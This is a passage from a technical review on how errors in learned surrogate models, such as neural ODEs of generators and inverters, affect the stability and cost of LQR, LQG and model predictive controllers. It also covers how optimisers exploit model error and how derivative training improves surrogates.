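Most of the remaining error comes from the false entry 0.0186 at the top of B̂. Setting it to zero and keeping all the other learned values would give a gain of (9.585, 3.618), so this entry accounts for about 0.033 of the 0.037 error in K₂. K₁ is almost perfect partly by luck, because the false entry in B̂ raises it by 0.026 while the other false entry, −0.0071 in the top left of Â, lowers it by 0.025.

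*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) studies such insensitivity in general. It calls a direction of error harmless if errors along it have no second-order effect on the cost of the resulting controller. Its example is the one-state system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise, with no penalty on control effort. The optimal controller cancels the state and depends only on a/b, so scaling a and b together is harmless. In continuous time, scaling the matrices A and B together is harmless whatever the penalty on control effort.

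In the discrete-time example, this freedom disappears when control effort is penalized. Data recorded under the optimal controller determine only the combined effect of a and b, so errors that preserve this effect stay hidden, and some of them now change the optimal gain. More generally, Vignola and colleagues show that if effort is penalized in every direction and A is invertible, every hidden error is harmless only if such data determine all the unknown parameters.

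### The cost of a small error

An error in the gain costs little at first because the correct gain minimises the cost. Near a minimum, a small step in any direction raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the step. In continuous time, with K* as the optimal gain and K̂ as the one from the surrogate, the excess cost is exactly

∫ (ΔK Δx)ᵀ R (ΔK Δx) dt, with ΔK = K̂ − K*

along the motion of the real loop.

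For the generator, the excess is about 0.005% of the optimal cost, whether the initial deviation is in the angle or in the speed. If every error in the learned matrices were ten times as large, so that A was wrong by 33% and B by 39%, the gain would be (9.63, 3.35) and the excess about 0.3%. The real loop would still be stable, with eigenvalues of −3.7 and −13.6. However, a and b would still be too large by similar amounts, as they are with the original errors, and this pattern is favourable.

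Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved the general rule for discrete-time systems. If the errors in A and B are both at most ε, and ε is small enough, a certainty-equivalent controller has an excess cost of at most

Ĵ − J* ≤ C₂ ε²

where C₂ depends on the system and the weights. The proof has two main steps. An error of ε in A and B changes the solution of the Riccati equation, and therefore the gain, by an amount proportional to ε. The excess cost then grows with the square of the change in the gain.

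Dean and colleagues had earlier analysed a robust controller, designed to stabilise every system within the estimated error. Its guaranteed excess cost is proportional to ε, compared with ε² for the certainty-equivalent controller, which therefore has the better guarantee when the model is accurate. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples N, so the guaranteed excess cost falls like 1/N for the certainty-equivalent controller and like 1/√N for the robust one.

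How small the error must be depends on the controller and the system. Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller ε for the certainty-equivalent controller than for the robust one. They also show that no single threshold works for every system. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = x(t) + ε u(t) and the learned one is x(t+1) = x(t). The error ε can be arbitrarily small, but the input has no effect in the learned system, so the Riccati equation has no stabilising solution.

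Dean and colleagues showed what can happen above the threshold. They simulated a slightly unstable system with three states and three inputs, and penalised control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviations. They estimated A and B by least squares from six-step runs, and repeated this 100 times. With 60 runs per estimate, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases, though in those it often performed better than the robust controllers. The designer could not tell from the calculation when it had failed, whereas the robust method returns no solution if the uncertainty is too large.

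The weights help explain the failures. They penalise control effort so heavily that even the ideal controller does little more than necessary. It leaves the closed-loop eigenvalues between 0.961 and 0.969, where 1 is the limit of stability. An error of just over 0.03 in the closed-loop matrix can therefore destabilise the loop. The generator's weights penalise control effort only lightly and leave a much larger margin.

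### What the Riccati bounds can certify

Several theorems give explicit limits on how far the Riccati solution P can move. This matters because P determines both the gain and the optimal cost. The bound by Newton and colleagues has the form

‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ (2 √(‖P‖ + 1) + ε f) ε f

for a sufficiently small ε. The factor f depends on the norms of the system and weight matrices and on c, the largest norm of the closed loop's resolvent. Mania and colleagues instead measure how much the closed loop can amplify a deviation before it dies out. Newton and colleagues don't claim that their bound is always tighter. Its advantages are that standard software can compute c, and that the designer may leave some states without a price, provided that those states would show up in the cost if they didn't die out by themselves.

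A designer can apply the bound with the learned system as the starting point, so that only ε is unknown. But for the generator, sampled every 20 milliseconds as in the training data, the conditions in the proof require ε to be below about one millionth. The errors in the learned matrices, converted to the same time step, are a few thousand times this limit. The main theorem of Mania and colleagues is stricter. Its constant contains the ninth power of a quantity that is nearly 2,000 here, so it would require an error below 10⁻¹⁵, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

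These theorems explain why small errors do so little harm, but their thresholds are too strict to use as acceptance tests for a surrogate. The thresholds have to hold for every system whose matrices have the given norms, and the proofs lose some precision at each step. Mania and colleagues say they chose a concise formula over the sharpest one. Direct calculation for the generator showed that errors above 30% can be acceptable.

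*Towards a Dimension-Free Understanding of Adaptive Linear Control* (Perdomo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement in a different way. Once the learned matrices are within a small fixed distance of the true ones, the excess cost depends on the error in B and on a weighted error in A, which is essentially a prediction error. The weights reflect how strongly the system moves in each direction under an exploratory controller, so errors in directions where it moves little add little to the weighted error.

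The result of Perdomo and colleagues applies to linear systems, with random noise added to every input during data collection, so it need not conflict with the finding that good predictions can hide bad derivatives. A model can't predict such data well without learning the effect of the input. Four runs with constant inputs, like those of Kang and colleagues, provide much weaker evidence of that effect.

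### The built-in margins of LQR

LQR controllers also tolerate a considerable amount of error without any bound on ε. Engineers usually express this tolerance in terms of the frequency response. Let L̂(iω) = K(iωI − Â)⁻¹B̂ be the learned loop gain, which is the factor by which a signal at frequency ω changes on one trip from the input through the model and the controller. It follows from the Riccati equation that

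|1 + L̂(iω)| ≥ 1

at every frequency. Instability begins when the real loop gain reaches −1, and the inequality keeps the learned one at least a distance of 1 away from that point.

Suppose the real loop gain is (1 + δ) L̂, where δ is a complex number that may vary with frequency. It equals −1 only if L̂ = −1/(1 + δ). When the real part of δ is above −0.5, that value is less than 1 away from −1, and L̂ never comes that close. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) concludes that the loop stays stable even if the gain is off by a factor of 2 in either direction, or the phase by 60 degrees. The same condition also allows the gain to be too large by any factor. The argument assumes that the real system and the model have the same number of growing modes when the controller is off.

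For the learned generator, LQR's margins guarantee that the loop is stable, which the resolvent test could not do using norms in the original units. The real part of 1 + δ stays between about 0.88 and 1.06 at all frequencies, above the required 0.5. However, calculating δ requires the real system's frequency response. Engineers can measure this response by adding small oscillations to the input, but a test of trajectory predictions doesn't provide it.

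These margins hold only if the controller measures every state. Many surrogates of real equipment have internal states that no sensor measures, and operators often have to estimate even a generator's rotor angle. The standard solution is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and continually corrects it with the measurements. LQR combined with a Kalman filter is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control.

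In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. His example is an unstable system with two states, of which the controller measures one. Suppose the real input is m times as strong as the filter assumes. For stability, the constant term of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial has to be positive:

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0

Here f = 2 + √(4 + q) grows with the penalty q on deviations, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) grows with the assumed strength σ of the disturbances. With q = σ = 1, the product d f is 17.9, so an input 6% stronger than expected causes instability. The tolerance shrinks toward zero as q and σ increase.

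For this system, *doyle counterexample* calculates that LQR with all states measured tolerates gains from 0.471 times the expected value to infinity and a phase error of 61.8 degrees. The LQG controller, which estimates the states, tolerates only 0.92 to 1.06 times the expected gain and a phase error of 9 degrees. Assuming extremely strong disturbances restored almost all of the lost margin in another version of the design, but left an upper gain margin of only 0.00002% in Doyle's original version. Margins with estimated states therefore have to be calculated for each design.

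Mania and colleagues prove that the ε² rule also holds for LQG if the errors are small enough. Their threshold depends on the system and can be arbitrarily small, so the result is consistent with Doyle's. The filter also uses the learned model, so errors affect both the gain and the state estimate. In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) designed a robust LQG controller for systems that are stable without control. Its cost grows in proportion to the model error, as with Dean and colleagues' robust controller.

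### A small error that reverses the damping

An overall error of 3% can hide a much larger error in a small but important entry. The lightly damped generator of Kang and colleagues has M = 0.1, D = 0.01 and a resting angle of 30 degrees, which gives

A = [0, 1; −8.66, −0.1]

The Frobenius norm of this matrix is 8.72, nearly all of it from the stiffness entry, −8.66. An error of 3.26%, the figure measured for the other generator, amounts to 0.28. If all of it were added to the damping entry, that entry would change from −0.1 to +0.18. The real part of the eigenvalues would then change from −0.05 to +0.09, and the surrogate would predict a growing oscillation when the generator's actual oscillation decays. An error of 1.15% of the norm, added to the same entry, is enough to cancel the damping.

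Errors in the top-left entry matter just as much, because the real part of the eigenvalues is half the sum of the two diagonal entries. A false value of −0.0071 there, like the one in the network's other generator model, would add 7% to the apparent damping.

Whether such an error matters depends on the controller. With the weights from the earlier example, the controller supplies almost all the damping, and changing the generator's entry to +0.18 raises the LQR gain on speed only from 3.43 to 3.46.

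The opposite error is more dangerous if the controller relies on the generator's own damping. Suppose the surrogate's damping entry is −0.38 instead of −0.1, again an error of 0.28. An engineer tunes a fast voltage regulator, which can weaken the damping of the rotor swing. If the regulator adds 0.2 to the damping entry, the surrogate's entry rises to −0.18, which still seems safe. But the real entry becomes +0.1, and each swing is about 11% larger than the one before. The small-signal model predicts that the swing will grow to about 20 times its original size within about a minute.

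The 3.26% error for the other generator didn't have this effect, because it left the damping ratio almost correct. For stability, the useful measure is the error in the real part of each slow eigenvalue relative to its true value. Here the error is up to 0.14, and the true value is 0.05.

### A lag that the model leaves out

The example treats the turbine's power as something the controller can set instantly. In reality, valves have to move and steam has to flow before the power changes. A simple description is a lag with time constant T, in which the mechanical power p follows the command u according to

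T p' = u − p

Suppose A and B are exactly right for the rotor, and the designer uses the ideal gain, (9.608, 3.622), without knowing about the lag. The closed loop now has three states, and its eigenvalues are the roots of

T λ³ + (1 + 0.5 T) λ² + (18.61 + 2 T) λ + 50.04 = 0

For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh criterion says that all roots have negative real parts exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two:

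(1 + 0.5 T)(18.61 + 2 T) > 50.04 T

This holds for lags up to 0.487 seconds, and also for lags above 38 seconds, which have no practical relevance here. At a lag of T = 0.5 seconds, the eigenvalues are −2.54 and +0.022 ± 6.27i. The rotor then swings about once per second and the swings double in size every 31 seconds, whereas without the controller the rotor would return to rest.

LQR's guaranteed margins don't cover this lag, which multiplies the loop gain by 1/(1 + iωT). The guarantee requires the real part of that factor to stay above 0.5, but it falls below 0.5 at frequencies above 1/T, or 2 radians per second, and the controller remains active up to about 18 radians per second. At the frequency of the growing swing, the lag reduces the controller's action to 30% of its intended strength and delays it by 72 degrees, so it no longer opposes the motion. A pure delay, such as one caused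 by a slow communication link, is worse because it shifts the phase without weakening the signal. The loop tolerates only about 0.08 seconds of pure delay.

Kang and colleagues could not have detected a turbine lag from their training data. They held the mechanical power constant in each run, so a lagging turbine would have settled at the commanded value before the run began. A neural ODE trained on such runs could learn the rotor's A and B perfectly and predict every test run of the same kind, yet still miss the lag. Measuring the error in A and B against a simulator without the lag would not reveal the omission either. A step in the command would reveal it if the power were sampled fast enough to show how it rises.

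A designer who suspects missing dynamics can lower the controller's gain by penalising control effort more heavily. Making the penalty 100 times larger (R = 10) reduces the gain to (0.677, 0.517). The Routh condition then holds for every positive T, so no first-order lag of this kind can destabilise the loop. Without a lag, deviations decay at about 1.5 per second instead of 3.3, so the controller takes roughly twice as long to bring the rotor back.

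However, the gentler controller depends more on the learned derivatives. A 10% error in a/b changes its K₁ by 3.6%, compared with 0.4% in the original design. In this example, making the controller more aggressive reduces its sensitivity to errors in A and B but makes it more vulnerable to states missing from the model. The weights that produce the small gain error Kang and colleagues found therefore also make the controller vulnerable to a lag in the turbine.

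## What happens when derivatives are chained over many time steps?

LQR uses A and B at a single operating point. Model predictive control (MPC), gradient tuning and some forms of policy training differentiate a cost over a predicted trajectory, which multiplies the surrogate's Jacobians together, one per time step. Small errors can grow in this product, especially if the system is unstable or poorly damped. Optimisers also tend to pick inputs for which the surrogate underestimates the cost. Re-planning from fresh measurements removes much of the resulting error, as does finishing the optimisation on a full model.

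### A product of step Jacobians

Suppose a surrogate predicts one step at a time, x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), and a planner minimises a cost J that adds up ℓ(x(k)) over N steps. Let A_k and B_k be the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input at step k, and let ℓ'_k be the derivative of the cost at that step. By the chain rule, the first input affects the total cost by

dJ/du_0 = ℓ'_1 B_0 + ℓ'_2 A_1 B_0 + ℓ'_3 A_2 A_1 B_0 + … + ℓ'_N A_(N−1) … A_2 A_1 B_0

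The last term contains N − 1 state Jacobians. To see what an error does to such a product, take a system with one state, in which each step multiplies a deviation by a constant factor. Let the surrogate's factor be 2% too large:

| True factor | Learned factor | True effect after 50 steps | Learned effect after 50 steps | Error in the sum of the first 50 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 21% |
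| 1.00 | 1.020 | 1 | 2.7 | 69% |
| 1.05 | 1.071 | 11.5 | 30.9 | 101% |

The relative error after 50 steps is the same in every row, a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. This hardly matters in the stable system, because the input has almost no effect by then, but in the unstable system the terms from the latest steps, which are the least accurate, dominate the gradient.

A 2% error per step is large if the steps are short. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the rate of growth or decay is wrong by about 1 per second. The neural ODE that Kang and colleagues trained on the example generator had a decay rate of 0.262 per second instead of 0.25, an error of only 0.02% per step.

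In an oscillating system, errors in frequency can do more harm than errors in decay. The same neural ODE oscillated 3.3% too fast. The example generator's swings die out before this error matters, but the lightly damped generator swings for much longer. A surrogate of that generator with the same relative error in frequency would be half a cycle ahead after 33 seconds. By then the real swing would still be a fifth of its original size, and the surrogate's derivative would have the wrong sign.

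When the optimiser tunes a feedback controller u = π(x), each A_k in the chain becomes A_k + B_k ∂π/∂x, the closed-loop Jacobian. If the controller already damps the system well, the product shrinks quickly and errors at late steps have little effect. Gradient tuning is therefore least reliable at the start, when the controller is still poor.

Even accurate Jacobians can give wrong sensitivities if the surrogate evaluates them at the wrong states. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an error of ε per step can grow to roughly ε L^H / (L − 1) after H steps, where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. Training on long predictions reduces this drift, but a surrogate can stay stable over a long prediction and still be wrong. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that this training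 pushes the eigenvalues of the learned Jacobian at an equilibrium into the region where the numerical solver is stable. That region depends only on the solver and its step size, not on the real system.

### How optimisers exploit model error

Let the surrogate's predicted cost for a plan u be J(u) + e(u), where J is the true cost and e is the error. Minimising this sum favours plans with a low true cost, but also plans with a very negative e, which look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true cost and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The plan with the lowest predicted cost then has an error of about −3.2 standard deviations, whereas the typical error in a test on random plans would be one standard deviation.

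When a plan has many inputs, a gradient step can change the error e much more than a random step of the same length. If e is linear with slope g, a random step of length r in d dimensions typically changes it by ‖g‖r/√d, while a step straight down the slope changes it by ‖g‖r. With 50 inputs, the second change is about seven times as large. The optimiser usually moves in other directions because its steps also depend on the true cost, but where the true cost is nearly flat, the error determines the direction.

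*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls planning "effectively an adversarial attack" on the model. For a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, the researchers trained a recurrent network on data from a conventional feedback controller and then optimised the valve settings by gradient descent through the network. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly, which was presumably rare in the training data, and the predicted trajectory deviated significantly from the real one.

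Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tracked this error during optimisation. Their models use camera images to predict how a robot's actions change its surroundings. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal, but the true distance did not improve. They then ran the planner's own plans in an accurate simulator and retrained the model on the results. This raised the success rate from 68% to 88% in the maze but left it unchanged at 76% and 80% in two other tasks. The added data therefore did not fix every failure, and they attribute the remaining failures to a rough cost surface with many local minima.

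Lower test error doesn't guarantee a better controller. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, compared networks that predict the motion of a four-legged robot. One large network, whose slopes were almost unconstrained for most of training, had the lowest multi-step prediction error, 0.75 compared with 0.87 for a smoothed network of the same size. But the motions planned with it had a cost of 89.5, compared with 11.8 for the smoothed network.

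### How far is the surrogate's optimum from the true one?

If the true cost is strongly convex, the error in the gradient limits how far off the optimum can be. Strongly convex means that the cost curves upwards by at least some λ > 0 in every direction. Let u* be the true optimum and û a point where the surrogate's gradient is zero. Strong convexity gives

λ ‖û − u*‖ ≤ ‖∇J(û) − ∇J(u*)‖ = ‖∇J(û)‖ = ‖∇J(û) − ∇Ĵ(û)‖

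where Ĵ is the surrogate's cost. The two equalities hold because ∇J(u*) and ∇Ĵ(û) are both zero.

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, express this in terms of the surrogate's own errors. Let E₀ be the error in its predicted output at û, and E₁ the error in the derivative of that output with respect to the input. For any such û within a given distance of u*,

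‖û − u*‖ < C (E₀ + E₁ + E₀E₁)

where C depends on the true system, the cost and the given distance. For MPC, the output is the whole trajectory, so E₁ includes everything that has built up in the chain. Both errors are also measured at û, the point the optimiser picked, so an average over random test data can't replace them.

Yao and colleagues use a simple function to show how a small ripple can trap an optimiser. The true cost is x², and the surrogate's is x² + (1/k) sin(kπx), for x between −1 and 1. With k = 100, the surrogate is never off by more than 0.01, but it has about a hundred local minima across the whole range, and gradient descent can stop at any of them.

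An accurate value does help an optimiser that finds the lowest of these minima. Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, prove a bound that needs no derivatives,

‖û − u*‖ ≤ 2 √(K M / μ)

where M is the largest prediction error over all permitted inputs, K is the sensitivity of the cost to the predicted states, and μ is the strong-convexity constant. In the example with k = 100, the same argument places the lowest minimum within 0.14 of the true one. Because of the square root, halving this distance requires a quarter of the error.

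Strong convexity is realistic for a grid only near an equilibrium, where the dynamics are almost linear and the cost is quadratic. After a large disturbance, the example generator can either return to its resting angle or pass the unstable equilibrium and slip by a full turn, so similar plans can have very different costs. An inverter at its current limit hardly responds to a larger command, so the cost is nearly flat in that direction. The cost also has a kink at the limit, which violates the smoothness assumption. Disconnecting customers is a discrete choice, so neither bound applies to it directly. Beja-Battais and colleagues concede that strong convexity is unlikely in general. Without it, they can still limit the extra cost to 2KM, but only if the optimiser finds the surrogate's global minimum.

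### What limits the harm

The most effective protection in MPC is usually feedback. Take the unstable one-state system again, with a true factor of 1.05 and a learned factor of 1.071, and let the input add directly to the state. To reach zero in one step, the planner chooses u = −1.071x, which leaves a deviation of −0.021x. If it never measures the state again, this deviation grows to 23% of the original over the next 49 steps. If it measures and re-plans at every step, each step reduces the deviation by a factor of almost 50. Re-planning doesn't help if the surrogate has the wrong sign for the effect of the input, because every new plan then moves the state in the wrong direction.

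*Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) analyses how model error and the planning horizon, N steps long, together affect MPC. Its bound on how much a small model error changes the optimal cost depends on L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch a deviation. The bound grows in proportion to N if L is below 1, to N³ if L equals 1, and to L^(2N) if L is above 1. A longer horizon brings MPC closer to the ideal infinite-horizon controller but accumulates more error, so an intermediate length is best. For the example generator, the bound grows exponentially even though the generator is stable, because a 20-millisecond step can stretch some deviations by 0.6% in the original units.

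These bounds are pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that the tolerable error does not have to shrink as the horizon grows. A good plan brings the system towards rest, so errors late in the plan act on ever smaller deviations. For an inverted pendulum with the same weights Q and R as the generator example, the paper guarantees stability for every horizon of at least 45 steps if the model error is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ relative to the size of the state and input.

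Liu and colleagues' formulas give an error limit of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for long horizons. Over the same step length of 0.1 seconds, the neural ODE of the generator has an error of around 0.02, thousands of times larger. Like the Riccati bounds, the theorem explains why MPC tolerates model error, but its conditions are too strict to certify a surrogate. Both analyses also assume that the model's equilibrium is exactly right, but a real grid's equilibrium changes whenever demand does. Liu and colleagues also leave out state constraints, such as voltage and frequency limits, although handling constraints is a main reason for using MPC.

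Shorter horizons reduce the number of Jacobians in the product. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes a method that differentiates through only a few steps and uses a separately trained network to estimate the cost of later steps. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts several steps at once, which removes the chain within each chunk. Neither method removes the problem, because the errors can move into the estimate of later costs or into the derivative of the longer prediction. For damping a rotor swing, a horizon much shorter than one swing also leaves out most of the motion the controller should influence. The Koopman controller of Korda and colleagues nevertheless worked with a one-second horizon.

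A trust region keeps the optimiser close to where the surrogate is likely to be accurate. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) does this with a penalty on transitions unlike those in the training data. In the fluid-flow experiments of Kong and Fresca, holding a neural controller near a simple feedback law during early training turned a slight loss into a gain. Staying near the data doesn't help if the derivatives are wrong there too, as they can be when the inputs hardly varied. Moore and colleagues choose a step size by testing each step of the optimiser on the surrogate itself, which protects against steps that are too long for the surrogate but can't reveal an error in it.

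Another option is to run each trajectory in the full simulator and take only the derivatives from the surrogate, as *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025) does. The Jacobians are then evaluated at the simulator's states, but their errors still multiply. This is practical only if the simulator is fast enough to run throughout training.

### Starting on the surrogate and finishing on the full model

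Beja-Battais and colleagues use a surrogate only to find a starting point. Their controller plans the movement of control rods in a nuclear reactor that has to follow the grid's demand for 24 hours, with one input for every ten minutes, or 144 in total. The optimiser uses the surrogate, which is 100 to 500 times faster than the full model, for up to 5% of its computing time. It then refines the resulting plan on the full model, so errors in the surrogate's derivatives no longer affect the gradient.

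They tested this on sudden changes to the demand schedule, with 20 runs and a limit of 20 iterations on the full model, or about 20 minutes. The table compares the cost after five iterations with that of an optimiser that starts from a plan with no rod movement:

| Starting point | Median change in cost | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Previous plan | −31% | +265% |
| Network that imitates optimal plans | −72% | +202% |
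| Plan optimised on the surrogate | −91% | +15% |

After ten iterations, none of the final plans violated the safety limits on the reactor's power distribution. However, the method depends on a good surrogate, and the results above come from a transformer. With two simpler networks, whose mean squared prediction error was about 50 times the transformer's, the median cost after five iterations was around 70% higher than without a surrogate. The transformer also gave no reliable benefit when trained on a tenth of the data.

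Beja-Battais and colleagues argue that a bad starting point can only slow the optimiser down. That is true of the safety limits if the optimiser has enough time to satisfy them, but a slow optimiser may have to stop with a poor plan. If the problem has several local minima, a bad start can also lead to the wrong one. In their worst run, the cost after 20 iterations was still 70% higher than without the surrogate.

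For grids, the method suits plans that engineers or operators have minutes or hours to compute. It is too slow to damp an inverter's oscillations in real time, but it could help tune the controller beforehand. Estimating a gradient for ten controller settings by finite differences takes 11 simulations, or nearly four hours if each EMT run takes 20 minutes and they run one after another. A surrogate that reduced the tuning iterations from ten to three would save about a day.

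### Planning without derivatives

Gradient-free planners avoid the product of Jacobians. The cross-entropy method, for example, simulates many random plans, keeps the best few and draws the next batch around them. Because it compares plans some distance apart, it is mostly unaffected by narrow ripples like those in the sine example. In the maze task of Agrawal and colleagues, its predicted and true results were almost the same.

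It can still choose a bad plan if the surrogate is wrong over a wide range. Moore and colleagues ran a sampling planner and a gradient-based one on the same networks. Walking robots are a hard case because the dynamics change abruptly when a foot touches the ground, somewhat as an inverter's do at its current limit. Out of five attempts each, the planners succeeded as follows:

| Network | One-step test error | Planner | Sideways trot | Gallop |
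|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.476 | Sampling | 0 | 4 |
| Standard | 0.476 | Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.571 | Sampling | 5 | 5 |
| Smoothed | 0.571 | Gradient | 5 | 5 |

Avoiding derivatives rescued the gallop but not the sideways trot. The smoothed network worked with both planners, even though its test error was higher.

Once the derivatives were usable, the gradient-based planner outperformed the sampling planner. With equal computing time, its cost was about half that of the sampling planner, and about a tenth with around 300 decision variables. Agrawal and colleagues trained their model to resist small worst-case changes in its inputs, and likewise found that gradient descent then matched or nearly matched the cross-entropy method on all six simulated tasks, and beat it on three, in about a tenth of the time. Sampling therefore seems most useful for plans with few inputs,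 or as a check on a gradient-based plan.

Policies can also be trained without the surrogate's derivatives. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies entirely inside frozen surrogates of vehicles and a robot arm, then tested them in the detailed simulator that had supplied the training data. A tracked vehicle reached 100 of 100 goals, and the arm reached 97 of 100. Zhang and Negrut chose their surrogates by accuracy over long predictions because they don't consider a low one-step error sufficient evidence. But wheeled-vehicle policies trained for one type of terrain performed much worse on others. A grid policy trained on a surrogate of one network layout could similarly perform worse when a line goes out of service.

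## Can training or built-in physics make the derivatives reliable?

Training and built-in physics can both make the derivatives much more reliable. Training on derivatives requires correct derivatives to learn from, which usually means extra simulator runs. Built-in physics makes some derivatives exact, but only if the assumed equations hold for the real equipment. Penalizing the network's Jacobian requires no reference derivatives, but it makes the derivatives smoother or more stable without making them more accurate. Several of these methods also rule out unstable behaviour in advance, so an engineer who uses them may miss a real instability.

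### Training on sensitivities

The most direct remedy is to include derivatives in the training data. Al-Janahi and colleagues do this for neural ODEs with a constant set-point u. They join the state x to its trajectory sensitivity s = ∂x/∂u, and a solver integrates both:

x' = f̂(x, u)

s' = (∂f̂/∂x) s + ∂f̂/∂u

The second equation adds no weights, because automatic differentiation computes both of its Jacobians from the same network f̂. Training then minimises a joint loss,

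L = mean ‖x̂ − x‖² + mean ‖ŝ − s‖²

Training this way takes more computation. The loss depends on first derivatives of the network, so its gradient contains second derivatives such as ∂²f̂/∂x². Al-Janahi and colleagues compute these by differentiating every entry of the Jacobians again, which requires a lot of computation when there are many states. Automatic differentiation can also compute the product (∂f̂/∂x) s directly, without forming the matrix, and this scales better. Each set-point still needs its own s, so for the four-node grid of Wolf and Hans, with 11 states and 8 set-points, the solver would have to integrate 99 variables instead of 11.

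The first test used a damped oscillator with ω_n = 2.5 and ζ = 0.3. The sensitivity-aware model learned from one run at u = 5 and the sensitivity along that run. The standard neural ODE learned from two runs, at u = 5 and u = 5.1. Both then predicted the motion for inputs between 1 and 10. The normalised mean squared errors at the worst input were:

| Quantity | Standard neural ODE | Sensitivity-aware model |
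|---|---|---|
| Position | 7.9 | 0.006 |
| Velocity | 1.27 | 0.0094 |
| Sensitivity of position | 81.9 | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity of velocity | 49.1 | 0.19 |

If these errors are relative to the mean square of the true signal, as is usual, the standard model's error in the sensitivity of position was about nine times the size of the true sensitivity. The new model's sensitivities were still wrong by about 40% at the worst input, although its positions were within 8%. The test also favours derivative training. Because the oscillator is linear, its true sensitivity is the same at every input, so the single sensitivity curve in the training data was correct for the whole test.

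The standard model, however, had almost no chance to learn the effect of the input from two such similar runs. Runs at u = 1 and u = 10 would have reduced the limit on its slope error by a factor of 90. Al-Janahi and colleagues did not test this, but for a linear system, two widely spaced runs would probably have closed most of the gap.

The second test replaced a generator on the IEEE 39-bus system with a model of a grid-following inverter, which synchronises to the grid's voltage. The models predicted the inverter's current after a 200-megawatt increase in load, for 37 voltage set-points between 1.036 and 1.045 per unit. Al-Janahi and colleagues had no equations to differentiate, so they estimated the derivatives by running pairs of simulations with set-points 0.00025 apart and dividing the difference in current by 0.00025. The standard model's error was low near its training set-points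 and rose between them, while the sensitivity-aware model's error was lower overall and varied less.

Both models learned from the same four simulations, so the improvement came from using the data differently. A slope error of δ changes the difference in current between neighbouring runs by only 0.00025 δ. The ordinary loss squares this difference, so the slope error barely affects it, whereas the joint loss includes δ² directly. Four evenly spaced set-points would again have been a stronger baseline. The results also cover only the predicted current, not the sensitivity. The simulator replayed a recorded voltage at the inverter's terminals, so the training sensitivities leave out how the inverter's current changes that voltage, an effect that matters on a weak grid.

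Finite differences need precise data because an error of ε in each current can change the computed sensitivity by 8,000ε. This is acceptable in a precise simulation but not with field measurements. The surrogate also reproduces any mistake in the simulator. If a coarse simulator omits a protection function, derivative training fits the network to the derivatives of a plant without that function.

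Zheng and colleagues measured a large drop in eigenvalue error for their hybrid inverter model, which is the clearest benefit for a grid component so far.

### Better steps from imperfect gradients

Derivative training can make a surrogate much more useful without making its gradient accurate. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this on 117 standard optimisation problems in which the optimiser can evaluate the objective but not its gradient. A small network trained on the points visited so far proposes steps, and the optimiser keeps a step only if the true objective falls enough. The optimiser accepted 70% of the proposed steps (7,488 of 10,650) with derivative training and 15% (496 of 3,354) without it.

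The optimiser alone solved 67 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 with the derivative-trained network and 66 with a network trained only on values. The derivative data required no extra computation, because the optimiser had already computed finite-difference gradients.

In a separate test, Bian and Xie measured the gradient error directly and found that derivative training reduced it only by a factor of 1.16 to 1.66. Even in the smallest region they tried, the largest gradient error was about 5.5% of the typical gradient, and a second hidden layer did not lower it. The contrast with the acceptance rates may come from where the training points lie. In the gradient test they were spread evenly around a centre, whereas an optimiser's points often lie along a few lines and give little information about slopes in other directions. Derivative data supply that information. When the network's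 gradient replaced the finite-difference gradient, the optimiser solved only 65 problems, two fewer than without a network. These results come from test functions rather than grids, but they support tuning a controller with a derivative-trained surrogate only if a trusted simulator checks each step.

A differentiable simulator supplies exact Jacobians. Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva (2026), in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples*, used such simulators for five control tasks and trained each model on 50 samples before control began. In CartPole, where a moving cart must swing up a pole, one sample gives 4 predicted values but 20 derivatives. In three of the tasks, models trained on derivatives controlled almost as well as the true dynamics from the start. Models trained only on values needed up to four more rounds of data.

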